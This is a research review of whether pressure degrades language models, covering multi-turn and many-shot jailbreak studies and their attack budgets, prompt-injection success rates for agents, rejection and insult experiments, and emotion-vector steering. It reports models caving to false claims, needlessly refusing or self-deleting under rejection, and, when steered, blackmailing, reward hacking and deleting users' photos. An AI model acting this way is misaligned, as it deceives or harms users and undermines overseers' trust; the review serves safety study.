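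| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 34% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64% | 44% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 67% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 76% | 28% |

By the third turn the rate has fallen sharply on every model, and the fourth and fifth turns together add only about half a percentage point to the total. If the models were steadily wearing down, the rate would rise from turn to turn. It rises only once, from 63% to 76% on Mistral. A mixture of fixed chances can't produce that increase, so something changed between the first and second turns, though it may have been the attacker, which chooses each message after reading the model's reply.

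The attacker's training rewarded early success by dividing the score for a successful reply by the turn number. When the researchers removed this weighting in a test on Qwen2.5, successes came later and the overall rate fell from 93% to 90%. An attacker trained for persistence might have shown a flatter pattern. A mixture of easy and hard requests would also produce falling rates, so these rates could hide some weakening.

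MultiBreak seems to suggest the opposite. Song and colleagues found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn attacks with the same harmful aims grew as the number of turns rose from two to six. In one of the categories where single-turn attacks did worst, six turns raised the success rate by 44.8%. But the single-turn prompts came from a different generator, and Song and colleagues had refined their own over several rounds by keeping the attacks that worked and retraining on them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of better-written prompts. The growing gap also doesn't show that refusals weakened the model, because the scripts are fixed in advance and later turns may simply contain the material that makes the attack succeed.

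*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that identical content could produce different outcomes depending on whether an attack delivered it in one turn or several, and that protection against one format did not guarantee protection against the other. If persistence were wearing models down, splitting the content over several turns should consistently favour the attacker.

The best evidence on the number of tries comes from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*. They took five published multi-turn attacks and ran each under two budgets. The generous one followed the original papers and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The tight one allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The results for GPT-5 show how much of an attack's reputation can depend on its budget:

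| Attack | Generous budget | Tight budget |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81% | 46% |
| FITD | 71% | 65% |
| XTeaming | 57% | 32% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% |

Under the tight budget, the success rates of three of the attacks fell by 20 to 35 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly measure how much the attacker was allowed to search. The drop supports the lottery-ticket explanation, since a restart gives the attacker another try while removing the earlier refusals from the model's context. The test is imperfect because the tight budget also shortened the conversations.

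A second experiment better isolates the effect of restarts. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of one fixed strategy, varied only by random sampling, with runs that each followed a different strategy from a prepared list. Success rose with the number of runs in both cases and reached about the same level. The fixed strategy made most of its gains in the first few runs. Since every full run was a new attempt, the attacker could benefit from persistence even though the model had no memory of earlier runs.

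Crescendo's results are harder to attribute to restarts, because its success rate held up without them. On GPT-4o it reached 79% within the tight budget. The conversation itself probably contributes to attacks like this one. In Crescendo and XTeaming, the two strongest attacks under controlled conditions, each message is a response to the model's last reply, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain their success. They also point out that the individual messages in multi-turn attacks can look harmless and encourage the model to cooperate. Such a conversation is closer to persuasion than to pressure, and there is no obvious reason it should produce frustration.

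The choice of judge matters about as much as the budget. When Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed, FITD's success rate on GPT-5 under the generous budget fell from 71% to 12%. With three judges and the tight budget, the five attacks succeeded on 8% to 25% of requests. A study that uses a lenient judge to score many turns can easily report a large rise in attack success that has little to do with the model.

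### Many-shot attacks: learning from the context

Many-shot attacks show that a model's chance of complying can rise steeply without extra tries or wear. Such an attack fills a long context with examples of a model answering harmful requests, then adds a new request. It exploits in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. People also use this ability for legitimate purposes, such as showing a model the format they want.

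Anil and co-authors described the attack in 2024. They found a power law linking the number of examples, n, to the negative log-likelihood of the forbidden reply:

−ln P(n) ≈ C n⁻ᵃ,

where P is the probability of the reply and C and a are constants. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the relationship on Llama 3.1 8B. To see what it implies, take the invented values C = 10 and a = 0.5. The probability is then about 0.005% with one example, 8% with 16 and 37% with 100.

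The attacker in this case makes a single request. Nobody has insulted the model or rejected its work, and the model didn't write the earlier replies that appear under its name. A rising chance of unsafe compliance therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is under strain, even if the rise is large and regular.

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept one harmful request fixed and put between 1 and 16 harmful examples before it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the internal activations for the request moved step by step from the region of harmful requests presented alone into the region of harmless ones.

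They describe this as a temporary version of fine-tuning, in which reading the examples has an effect similar to training on them. In their approximation, N examples shift the activations Z for the request by

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z ∇L_i,

where L_i is the training loss on example i, the gradients are with respect to the weights, and η is a step size. The weights themselves never change. The equation gives a plausible direction for the shift, but it averages over the examples, so it doesn't explain why more of them push the model further unless η grows with N. The observed drift is better evidence than the derivation.

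The proposed defence, which follows from the same account, adds one example of a refusal after the harmful request, immediately before the model replies. On HarmBench, this cut the success rate of the many-shot attack from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o. Putting the same example at the start of the context left Llama's rate at 58%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test. A few well-placed lines of text could undo most of the attack's effect, which is much better explained by the model responding to the current contents of its context than by the model being worn out.

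More examples generally raised the success rate, though not on every model. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 22% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. For Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked at 63.5%, but the paper reports this figure for 32 examples in its main results and for 64 in a later test, so it is unclear exactly how the rate changed with the number of examples for that model. The attacks succeeded less often on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, at 10.7% and 12.1% with 256 examples.

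These models are from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may well do better. But resistance to many-shot attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to other kinds. Against GPT-4o, the many-shot attack succeeded on only 10.2% of the HarmBench requests, while one multi-turn attack succeeded on 89.3% of them.

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that length alone could weaken a model's refusals, even when the examples in a long context were harmless. Some models had become better at resisting harmful examples but more vulnerable to long contexts filled with safe ones. Experiments on attacks therefore need a neutral conversation of equal length as a control, just as experiments on errors do.

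### Attempt counts for agents

For agents, the most relevant attack is often prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, file or other material the agent reads. The attacker can try again with the next page, and the agent's operator may never see the earlier failed attempts.

VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report published with the model. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

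The first set of figures is far from what a constant chance of success would produce. At 17.8% per attempt, cumulative success would have passed 99% by the 25th attempt. But among the cases that survived the first attempt, each later attempt succeeded only about 0.7% of the time on average, evidently because the easy targets fell early and the difficult ones remained. The agent's setting also made a much larger difference than any plausible wear, since success against the same model went from 78.6% in one setting to zero in another.

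Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the largest safety gains for agents over Claude Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and web browsing. It also describes the emotional tone of the model's behaviour as neutral to mildly positive in training, deployment and behavioural tests. It covers the two subjects in separate chapters, and overall averages can't show whether the model was easier to attack in the sessions where its tone was worst.

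### Signs of strain in attack experiments

None of the attack experiments described here compared success rates with a frustration score, a self-report or a reading of an emotion-like direction. *PsychJail* comes closest in vocabulary because it sorts models into "psychological profiles", but these describe which persuasive tactics work on each model, and Feng and colleagues present them as a conjecture. The drift that Chen and colleagues measured in their many-shot experiment is an internal reading, but it tracks how far a harmful request has come to resemble a harmless one. It could serve as a warning of unsafe compliance even if it has nothing to do with distress.

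Researchers could easily add a measure of strain to an attack log, but a simple analysis of the result would be badly biased. Suppose a model starts to sound exasperated after nine refusals, but the exasperation doesn't affect what it does next. In the invented set of 100 requests, the next try succeeds 10.5% of the time at the start and 3.4% of the time after nine failures. Strain would seem to make the model safer, but the success rate falls because only difficult requests last long enough to exasperate it. A fair comparison would have to match runs by request as well as by number of attempts.

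## Experiments that reject, insult or contradict the model

Repeated rejection makes a few models write distressed text, and many models give up positions they should keep when they are repeatedly contradicted. Researchers have mostly measured the two effects in separate experiments, with different models and tasks. Comparing the results still shows when each effect tends to appear and in which models.

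### Rejection and frustrated text

Soligo and colleagues cite press reports of Gemini models berating themselves, in one case while deleting a user's project. They tried to produce such behaviour in controlled experiments, testing nine models under eight conditions of five kinds.

| Kind | Turns | What the model faces |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 3 | A number puzzle with no solution and two neutral rejections |
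| Simple questions | 3 | A question such as the capital of France and two neutral rejections |
| Varied tones | 3 | An impossible puzzle and aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic rejections |
| Extended | 8 | An impossible puzzle and seven neutral rejections |
| Ordinary requests | 5 | A message from a collection of real chatbot conversations and four neutral rejections |

The frustration score depends on the most negative sentence in each reply, so one outburst in a long, otherwise calm answer is enough for a high score. Repeated attempts at a problem don't count unless the model also uses emotional language.

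Scores of 5 or more count as high frustration. Gemma 3 27B reached that level in 35% of its replies overall and in more than 70% of the eight-turn conversations. Google's Gemini models also scored high, but they didn't become incoherent as Gemma did. The other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, stayed below 1% in the eight-turn test.

Gemma's average score in that test rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, the score stayed at about 1.7, even though those puzzles were also impossible. Being stuck for many turns was therefore not enough to produce the rise.

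Much of the escalation in Gemma's frustration seems to come from the model continuing its own earlier text, much as it repeats its earlier mistakes in long tasks. When the rejections remained but a placeholder hid Gemma's earlier replies, the average frustration score rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. About 14% of replies scored high by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were visible. Pasting the whole exchange into a single message produced almost the same frustration as the live conversation, with an average score of 5.7 by the eighth turn. The frustrated tone will therefore probably return if an operator restarts Gemma and gives it the full log.

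In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah extended the rejections to twenty turns, by which point Gemma 3 27B's frustration score on maths problems averaged 8.0. Insults such as "Are you stupid?" raised frustration no more than flat rejections did, and the scores under insults levelled off earlier and at a lower value. The replies to insults also blamed the user more and the model less, which leads Shah to suggest that an insult gives the model someone to push back against.

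After five or ten turns, Shah also rewrote Gemma's earlier replies in a calm tone and then resumed the rejections. Frustration returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that the frustration isn't stored in the conversation history and that the model produces it anew whenever a user keeps rejecting its answers. But frustration takes about as long to reach that level in a new conversation. In Soligo and colleagues' test, the average had reached 5.5 by the eighth turn. The rewrite may therefore have partly reset the frustration, and further rejection then raised it again.

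### Whether the work gets worse

None of these scores shows that frustrated models make more mistakes. Soligo and colleagues didn't measure accuracy under rejection, and couldn't have done so on the impossible puzzles, which have no correct answer. An earlier, smaller run included some solvable puzzles, but they report only frustration scores for it. They write that their tests mostly produced self-deprecation rather than changes in behaviour. The exceptions were some refusals, as when Gemini Flash said it would no longer respond to messages such as "Wrong".

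Their transcripts contain a few decisions that a reader can check. One request was about a "De Monsa rule", which probably doesn't exist. Gemma 3 12B, whose reply scored 8, apologised at length and placed the rule in the United States Copyright Act. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose reply scored 4, declined to make something up. Grok 4.1, whose reply scored 6, accused the user of a jailbreak tactic but still maintained that it could find no such rule. These are each model's highest-scoring replies to ordinary requests, not a random sample, but they show that a model can sound frustrated whether or not it invents an answer.

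Shah's experiment comes closer to measuring a decision. The system prompt let Gemma write a command to delete itself if it became too frustrated. By the twentieth turn, it had done so in 49% of the maths conversations and 36% of those that began with ordinary requests. When the user accepted the answers and moved on, the rate was close to zero. In one example, Gemma wrote the command after the user rejected its answers to an elementary problem about the price of a bat and a ball thirteen times. Giving up on such an easy problem is a needless refusal. But the prompt tied the command to frustration, so the experiment can't show that frustrated models give up when nobody has suggested it.

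Telling Gemma "Great effort! You're getting closer!" while still rejecting its answers cut self-deletion on maths to about a quarter. But the conversations that lasted all twenty turns ended with more frustration than under neutral rejection, which Shah likens to a pressure cooker. This may only be because about half of the conversations under neutral rejection had already ended in self-deletion. Those probably included many of the conversations with the most frustration, which would leave a calmer group to measure at the end.

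### Training the frustration away

Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all high-frustration text from Gemma's replies by training it on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, each pair answering the same impossible puzzle. The training used direct preference optimisation, which made calm replies more likely and frustrated ones less likely. The effect carried over to simple questions and ordinary requests, which were not in the training data.

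Gentler methods reduced frustration less. Reassuring messages lowered the average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Training Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies did not reduce frustration. Training it on replies in the style of an enthusiastic teacher slightly increased frustration, perhaps because the model learned to write wordier answers.

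After the successful training, Gemma did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, which shows that the training did no general harm. Those tests contain no rejections, so they don't show whether a calmer Gemma is more reliable under pressure.

The training also did little to help a model that was already spiralling. Soligo and colleagues took replies that scored 7 or more, cut them off 200 tokens before the end and had several models continue them. The trained Gemma still scored 5 or more in 38% of its continuations, and no model recovered consistently. A new message from the user may work better than letting the model continue its reply, since Jhaveri and colleagues found that Gemma's frustration fell to near zero after one neutral turn.

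Shah used a different method, consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with or without pressure. The training set paired 1,868 conversations full of rejections with calm replies, most of which Gemma had written when asked the same question only once. After training, no reply at turn 20 scored 5 or more. Self-deletion fell to zero on maths and to 1.6% on ordinary requests.

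The trained model also refused 87% of the harmful requests in a jailbreak test, up from 49%. That test involved no repeated rejection, so frustration probably hadn't caused the original model's unsafe compliance. Shah's explanation is that the training made Gemma steadier under many kinds of pressure, but it may simply have made the model more likely to refuse. Shah doesn't report how often it refused harmless requests. The training had mixed effects on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Resistance to misleading hints rose from 65% to 71% on one test, but on a second set of biases the model did slightly worse overall, and much worse when the prompt contained a distracting argument.

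### Contradicting the model's answer

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions directly. A simulated user asked a question and, after the model answered, pushed a different answer three times, more directly each time. The study tested eight recent models with reasoning turned off, each on 200 questions under 13 kinds of pressure. Two judge models labelled every reply.

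The models' answers depended far more on how hard the user's claim was to check than on how the user argued for it. By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about established facts, 6.4% of those about logic puzzles where a single clue refutes the claim, and 29.7% of those about puzzles that require combining many clues. They endorsed the user's position in 77.0% of conversations about personal choices, but such choices have no correct answer, so agreeing is not necessarily an error.

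Even the 29.7% overstates the damage, because it includes puzzles the models couldn't reliably solve. Yang and colleagues used each model's first answers in the other twelve conditions to sort the harder puzzles into those it could reliably solve and those it couldn't. On puzzles they could reliably solve, models gave up the solution in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310). On the others, they adopted the user's answer in 35.5%. Models would usually have got those puzzles wrong in a fresh session too, so only the 3.5% clearly counts as degraded decisions.

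Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna took the test again with maximum reasoning. Neither adopted a wrong answer in any of the almost 1,200 graded conversations about logic puzzles and systems of equations. GPT-5.6 Luna's first answers to the harder puzzles improved from 24% correct to 98%. Most of the apparent weakness under pressure was due to the models' inability to check the claim.

Emotional language didn't raise the adoption rate. Over all the questions, the rate was 15.0% with plain repetition, 13.2% when the user added an emotional opening and 12.9% with a fallacious argument. But the user only expressed their own joy, despair, anxiety or relief and never insulted the model, so the result doesn't show what abuse would do.

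The user's emotions did affect some conversations about personal choices. When the user's mood turned from joy to despair, Claude Sonnet 5's endorsement rate dropped from 85% to 30% in a single turn. That may have been a sensible response to someone in distress.

### Sixty models in nine scenes

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) put 60 models from 13 companies through scripted conversations with four user messages each. In one, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In others, a user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take, or approval for quitting a job to day-trade. Parikh decided in advance what position the model should keep, and six language models labelled whether the model in each transcript kept it or gave way.

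Newer and more capable models gave way less often. The rank correlation between how often models gave way and their score on a public capability index was −0.64 on the first three scenes. It was −0.69 in Parikh's replication, which used six more scenes and a slightly different set of models. Capability and release date are so closely correlated that the data can't show which of them matters.

Differences between companies were large but less certain. On the six later scenes, Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of runs, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%, but the differences between companies on the first three scenes were not statistically significant. Much of the gap on the later scenes comes from one scene, in which a nursing student plans to drop out in the last semester to run an online shop. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way in both runs of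 that scene, and seven of them gave way in no other scene. They typically warned the user twice and then apologised for the warnings, which many people would consider reasonable.

The companies' models differed more reliably in style. For example, Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, while OpenAI's did so less than average. A monitor based on tone would therefore have to account for each company's usual style.

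Parikh's labels also allow a rough check on apologies, the mildest sign on Soligo and colleagues' scale. In the first three scenes, Google's models held their position and apologised in 43% of runs, and gave way and apologised in 22%. They gave way in 25% of runs in total, so nearly all the failures contained an apology, but the models also held firm in about two-thirds of the runs with an apology. An alarm triggered by apologies would have caught most failures but also raised many false alarms. Even this overstates how well apologies predict failure, because the labels cover whole transcripts and some apologies may have come after the failure. Others may have been part of the failure itself, since in the scenes about bad plans, taking back a warning counts as giving way, and an apology is a common way to do that.

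### Threats, stress and sad news

*The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested eleven models on 291 tasks that require them to recognise an unanswerable question, ask for clarification or find errors in a proposed solution. Some versions of the prompt threatened the model with shutdown, replacement or modification, and some ended with an instruction to comply, such as "Do not refuse to answer".

The threat and the instruction together significantly lowered accuracy in eight models, by 12 to 30 percentage points. The threat alone changed accuracy by less than three points in every model. The instruction with a harmless message also significantly lowered accuracy in the same eight. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lost the most, answered the answerable questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on the unanswerable ones fell from 100% to 15.7% because it picked an answer instead of declining.

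Threats alone did not cause the collapse, which fits Kumar's conclusion that the instruction did, but adding a threat to the instruction made the loss larger or smaller in some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 9 points with the instruction in a harmless setting and 30 with the threat added. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 27 points in the harmless setting and 16 with the threat. The task also makes it hard to tell confusion from obedience, since a model told not to decline can only score well by disobeying.

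Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, gave models from eight families fifteen sad news stories in a row. Most models' scores on a depression questionnaire rose over roughly the first eight rounds, then levelled off, and in several models fell again. Despite the large shift in self-reported mood, performance on translation, summarising and factual questions typically changed by no more than 1%. Story continuations changed much more, and the judge model often preferred those written after the sad news. However, reading bad news is a different kind of pressure from having one's work rejected.

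The idea that models have an optimal level of stress goes back to *StressPrompt* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They wrote 100 system prompts, had 20 people rate how stressful each one was, and tested several open models with the prompts. They report that performance peaked at moderate stress, in line with the Yerkes–Dodson law, the psychological principle that people perform best at intermediate levels of arousal.

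Their own figures give this inverted U little support. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3 8B scored 27.5% with the least stressful prompts, 56.0% at level 5 and 53.0% at level 10. The drop from level 5 to level 10 is small, and the model still scored higher with the most stressful prompts than with the ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt (35.1%). A score of 27.5% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the prompts may have affected whether the model gave its answer in a usable form more than how well it reasoned. Phi-3-mini's score on the same test stayed between 69.8% and 70.1% at every level.

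A more recent experiment did find an effect on safety. In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put stories about events such as an ambush or a hurricane into the system prompt and then made harmful requests. The models complied with 2.61% of the requests after stressful stories and 1.58% after neutral texts. Analyzed individually, five of the ten models showed a significant increase.

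The extra risk is about one request in a hundred. This estimate comes from only five stressful stories and two neutral ones, so peculiarities of those stories could account for some of the difference. In the five open models, scores on anxiety and depression scales also correlated with attack success across the stories. But the stressful stories cluster together on both measures, which would also happen if each story affected the questionnaire answers and the refusals separately.

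Research on rudeness alone has found small and inconsistent effects. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), which covers four models on multiple-choice questions, reports accuracies of 76.47% for the rudest wording and 75.82% for the politest in one comparison. It also describes an experiment in which rude prompts lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT and Llama on some humanities questions but had little effect on Gemini. Abuse may also do harm that accuracy on single questions doesn't measure. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) distinguishes between setting a boundary while continuing to help, pausing, and ending the conversation. Ending the conversation leaves a harmless task undone, even if every earlier answer was correct.

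### Whether the damage builds up

Gemma's expressed frustration builds up over many turns, but most false concessions come early. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 84.0% of the concessions that lasted to the end began with the reply to the first push, 9.3% with the reply to the second and 6.6% with the reply to the third. About 11% of all conversations produced a lasting concession on the first push. Among conversations that had not yet produced one, the rate was 1.4% on the second push and 1.0% on the third. The rate fell even though the user became more direct each time.

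As with repeated attacks, the models could be weakening somewhat even though the rate falls. The 84.0% also includes personal choices, where at least 92% of each model's concessions came at the first push, so the share for the other questions must be below 84.0%. Still, nothing here suggests that the third contradiction is more dangerous than the first.

Failures came at different points in Parikh's scenes. Of the runs that failed in the doctor's note scene, 94% did so in the first reply, before the user had applied any pressure. In the day-trading scene, every failure came on the third or fourth turn. Because the scripted messages change from turn to turn, late failures may be responses to a particular message rather than to accumulated pressure. In the nursing-school scene, for example, most failures came on the third turn, when the user asks, "Can you just be happy for me?" Sending that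 message on the first turn would help to separate the two explanations.

Self-deletion is the best candidate for damage that accumulates, but its total of 49% over twenty turns is ambiguous too, because a constant 3.3% chance per turn would produce the same total.

This timing is a problem for any warning based on frustrated text. On ordinary requests, no model in Soligo and colleagues' test scored 5 or more before the third turn. If the same held in Yang and colleagues' conversations, most of the lasting concessions would have come earlier, in the reply to the first push. A warning triggered at a score of 5 would be better suited to catching an agent about to give up than one about to agree with a falsehood.

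### Calm models that yield

Models that show almost no frustration also give way, and some do so often. The table shows the share of eight-turn conversations with high frustration in Soligo and colleagues' test. It also shows two measures of decisions: how often each company's models gave way in Parikh's later scenes, and how much accuracy one or two of its models lost when Kumar's test included both the threat and the instruction.

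| Company | High frustration | Gave way | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Over 70% (Gemma 3 27B) | 44% | 15 points (Gemma 3 27B), 16 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| OpenAI | Under 1% (GPT-5.2) | 38% | 12 points (GPT-5.4) |
| xAI | Under 1% (Grok 4.1) | 12% | 21 points (Grok 4.20) |
| Anthropic | Under 1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 7% | 1 point (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The comparison is rough because the models in each row differ from one test to the next. But OpenAI's models gave way almost as often as Google's despite a huge difference in expressed frustration, and xAI's model lost more accuracy than Google's Gemma did. A calm tone is therefore poor evidence that a model will hold its position.

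Testing whether a single model does worse in the sessions where it sounds most frustrated requires measuring frustration and performance in the same conversations. Differences between companies can't show this. Jhaveri and colleagues measured both in Gemma and found that rejection made it sound more frustrated but didn't make it worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

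## Emotion-like representations inside models and what steering them does

A model's activations may reveal more about its next decision than its tone does. Steering changes the activations but not the conversation, so it can test whether a state affects decisions. It has made models blackmail, cheat and pick harmful options far more often than usual. It is less clear whether the same states become strong enough to affect decisions in an ordinary bad session, and a monitor depends on that.

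### Making an emotion vector

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations at each layer, or stage of computation. They averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then, and then averaged over all the stories for that emotion. The result, m_e, still contains whatever all the stories have in common. Subtracting the average over all the emotions, m̄, leaves what is distinctive about one of them:

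v_e = m_e − m̄.

Some of what remains has nothing to do with emotion. To remove it, they recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the directions u_i along which these varied most, taking enough of them to account for half of the variance. They then subtracted the part of v_e that lies along those directions:

v̂_e = v_e − Σ (u_i · v_e) u_i.

This is the emotion vector. Most of the results use readings from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

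The vectors respond to the right kinds of text, and the one for "desperate" promotes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". This is weak evidence on its own, because simple word associations can produce similar results. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averages of static word vectors, which represent each word by the same numbers in every context, can identify the emotion in a story even when the writer was forbidden to name it.

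A test with drug doses is harder to explain this way. A user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading just before the model's reply went up and the "calm" reading went down. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The larger dose raised the "terrified" reading, but only in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with the rest of the message. *World Properties without World Models* says that averaged word vectors can't test such graded scenarios, and that these scenarios and steering are the most likely sources of evidence about the model itself.

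### Readings follow the passage

Sofroniew and colleagues found that an emotion vector mostly reflects the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, not a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story, the vector reflects the character's emotions and may return to reflecting Claude's own situation when the story ends.

In eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the model's, such as a complaint about a useless answer, readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87).

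Earlier text still affects the emotion readings. In one test, a user says their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The "happy" reading stayed higher when the marriage was going well, especially just before the reply. The model can attend to earlier tokens, so it can respond to a bad history without a continuous internal mood. This fits the finding that Gemma's expressed frustration almost disappeared after one neutral turn.

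A monitor should therefore measure these representations at the last token before a reply rather than average them over a whole session. The average could be high because the agent has been reading angry emails between other people. However, a measurement at the last token mainly concerns the reply that follows.

### Steering towards desperation

In one Anthropic experiment, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another experiment, the model has to write code that passes impossible tests, and the researchers count how often it reward hacks, meaning it passes the tests without solving the task.

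According to Jhaveri and colleagues, steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% and the reward hacking rate from 5% to 70%. Steering towards calm lowered both. The blackmail results come from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released model rarely blackmails.

The model did not always sound distressed when it cheated. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that steering the model away from calm increased cheating and produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering it toward desperation increased cheating just as much, but some of the reasoning read as composed and methodical. A monitor that checked only for emotional language would have missed those cases.

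Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, though an alarm that added up negative emotions would register the change as an improvement.

### A pain direction and harmful choices

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They defined pain broadly, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure. Their method resembles the one for emotion vectors, but it compares sentences about pain with sentences about fear, anger, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The resulting direction separated the pain sentences from the others in every model.

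Several kinds of adversarial pressure raised the pain reading. Across short test conversations, gaslighting put it 0.85 standard deviations above average, repeated rejection 0.72, and anger and insults 0.64. The reading fell when users described their own suffering. Threats of shutdown had little effect on it (0.23) but a larger effect on the fear reading (0.70). The target of the hostility mattered as well as the wording. When users aimed the same insults at themselves, the pain reading rose only about half as far above its level in neutral conversations.

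To test whether the pain direction affects decisions, the researchers had three Qwen 2.5 models choose between two buttons with stated effects. They first fine-tuned the models not to answer that an AI feels no pain, so the released versions may choose at different rates. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first option in each pair. The random directions had the same size as the pain direction.

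| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the photos or delete spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Carry out a harmful request or decline | 9% | 41% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Agree with a false claim or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |
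| Give a low-effort answer or a thorough one | 3% | 10% | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| End the conversation or continue | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

Pain steering made the model destructive but barely changed some other kinds of decision. The steered model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly, compared with 137 without steering, and it agreed with false claims less often than under random steering. These results are evidence against treating strain as a single state that makes every decision worse.

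Steering in random directions raised unsafe compliance from 9% to 41%, so some of the increase also comes from disturbing the model in any direction. In the largest model, pain steering lowered accuracy on simple two-option questions from 100% to 76.5%, which suggests a more general disruption.

The destructive choices are hard to interpret as preferences because the steered model often named the harmful button both when asked which would be better to press and when asked, in a separate prompt, which would be worse. It also did not seem to be seeking relief, since it pressed a button described as ending its pain with no downside 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering.

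### Reward and hidden valence

Reward during training may use a similar internal scale. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) rewarded and punished models in a maze with no emotional content, then extracted a direction for each outcome. The two directions were almost exactly opposite. Steering with the punishment direction produced negative self-reports, uncertainty, excessive backtracking and refusals. The same happened in models never trained on the maze, so the researchers conclude that training uses an existing representation of how well things are going. Excessive backtracking and needless refusals resemble what an operator might see in a stuck agent more than blackmail does.

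Such a state can also influence a choice without changing any text. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), models described visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then had each model process its text again, unchanged, and added a positive or negative direction only during the passages about one zone. This left a trace in the cache where models save intermediate results for earlier tokens. The researchers then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

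The more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured that zone. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-32B. The effect was about as strong when the passages described visits by a person called Maya, so the models seem to have learned that a place was good or bad rather than how they themselves had felt there.

Without steering, the cache contains only what the model would compute again from the same text, so an ordinary bad session leaves no hidden state that could carry over into a fresh context.

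### Drift away from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, whether or not it is distressed. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The axis is the average activation in the model's default character minus the average over the roles.

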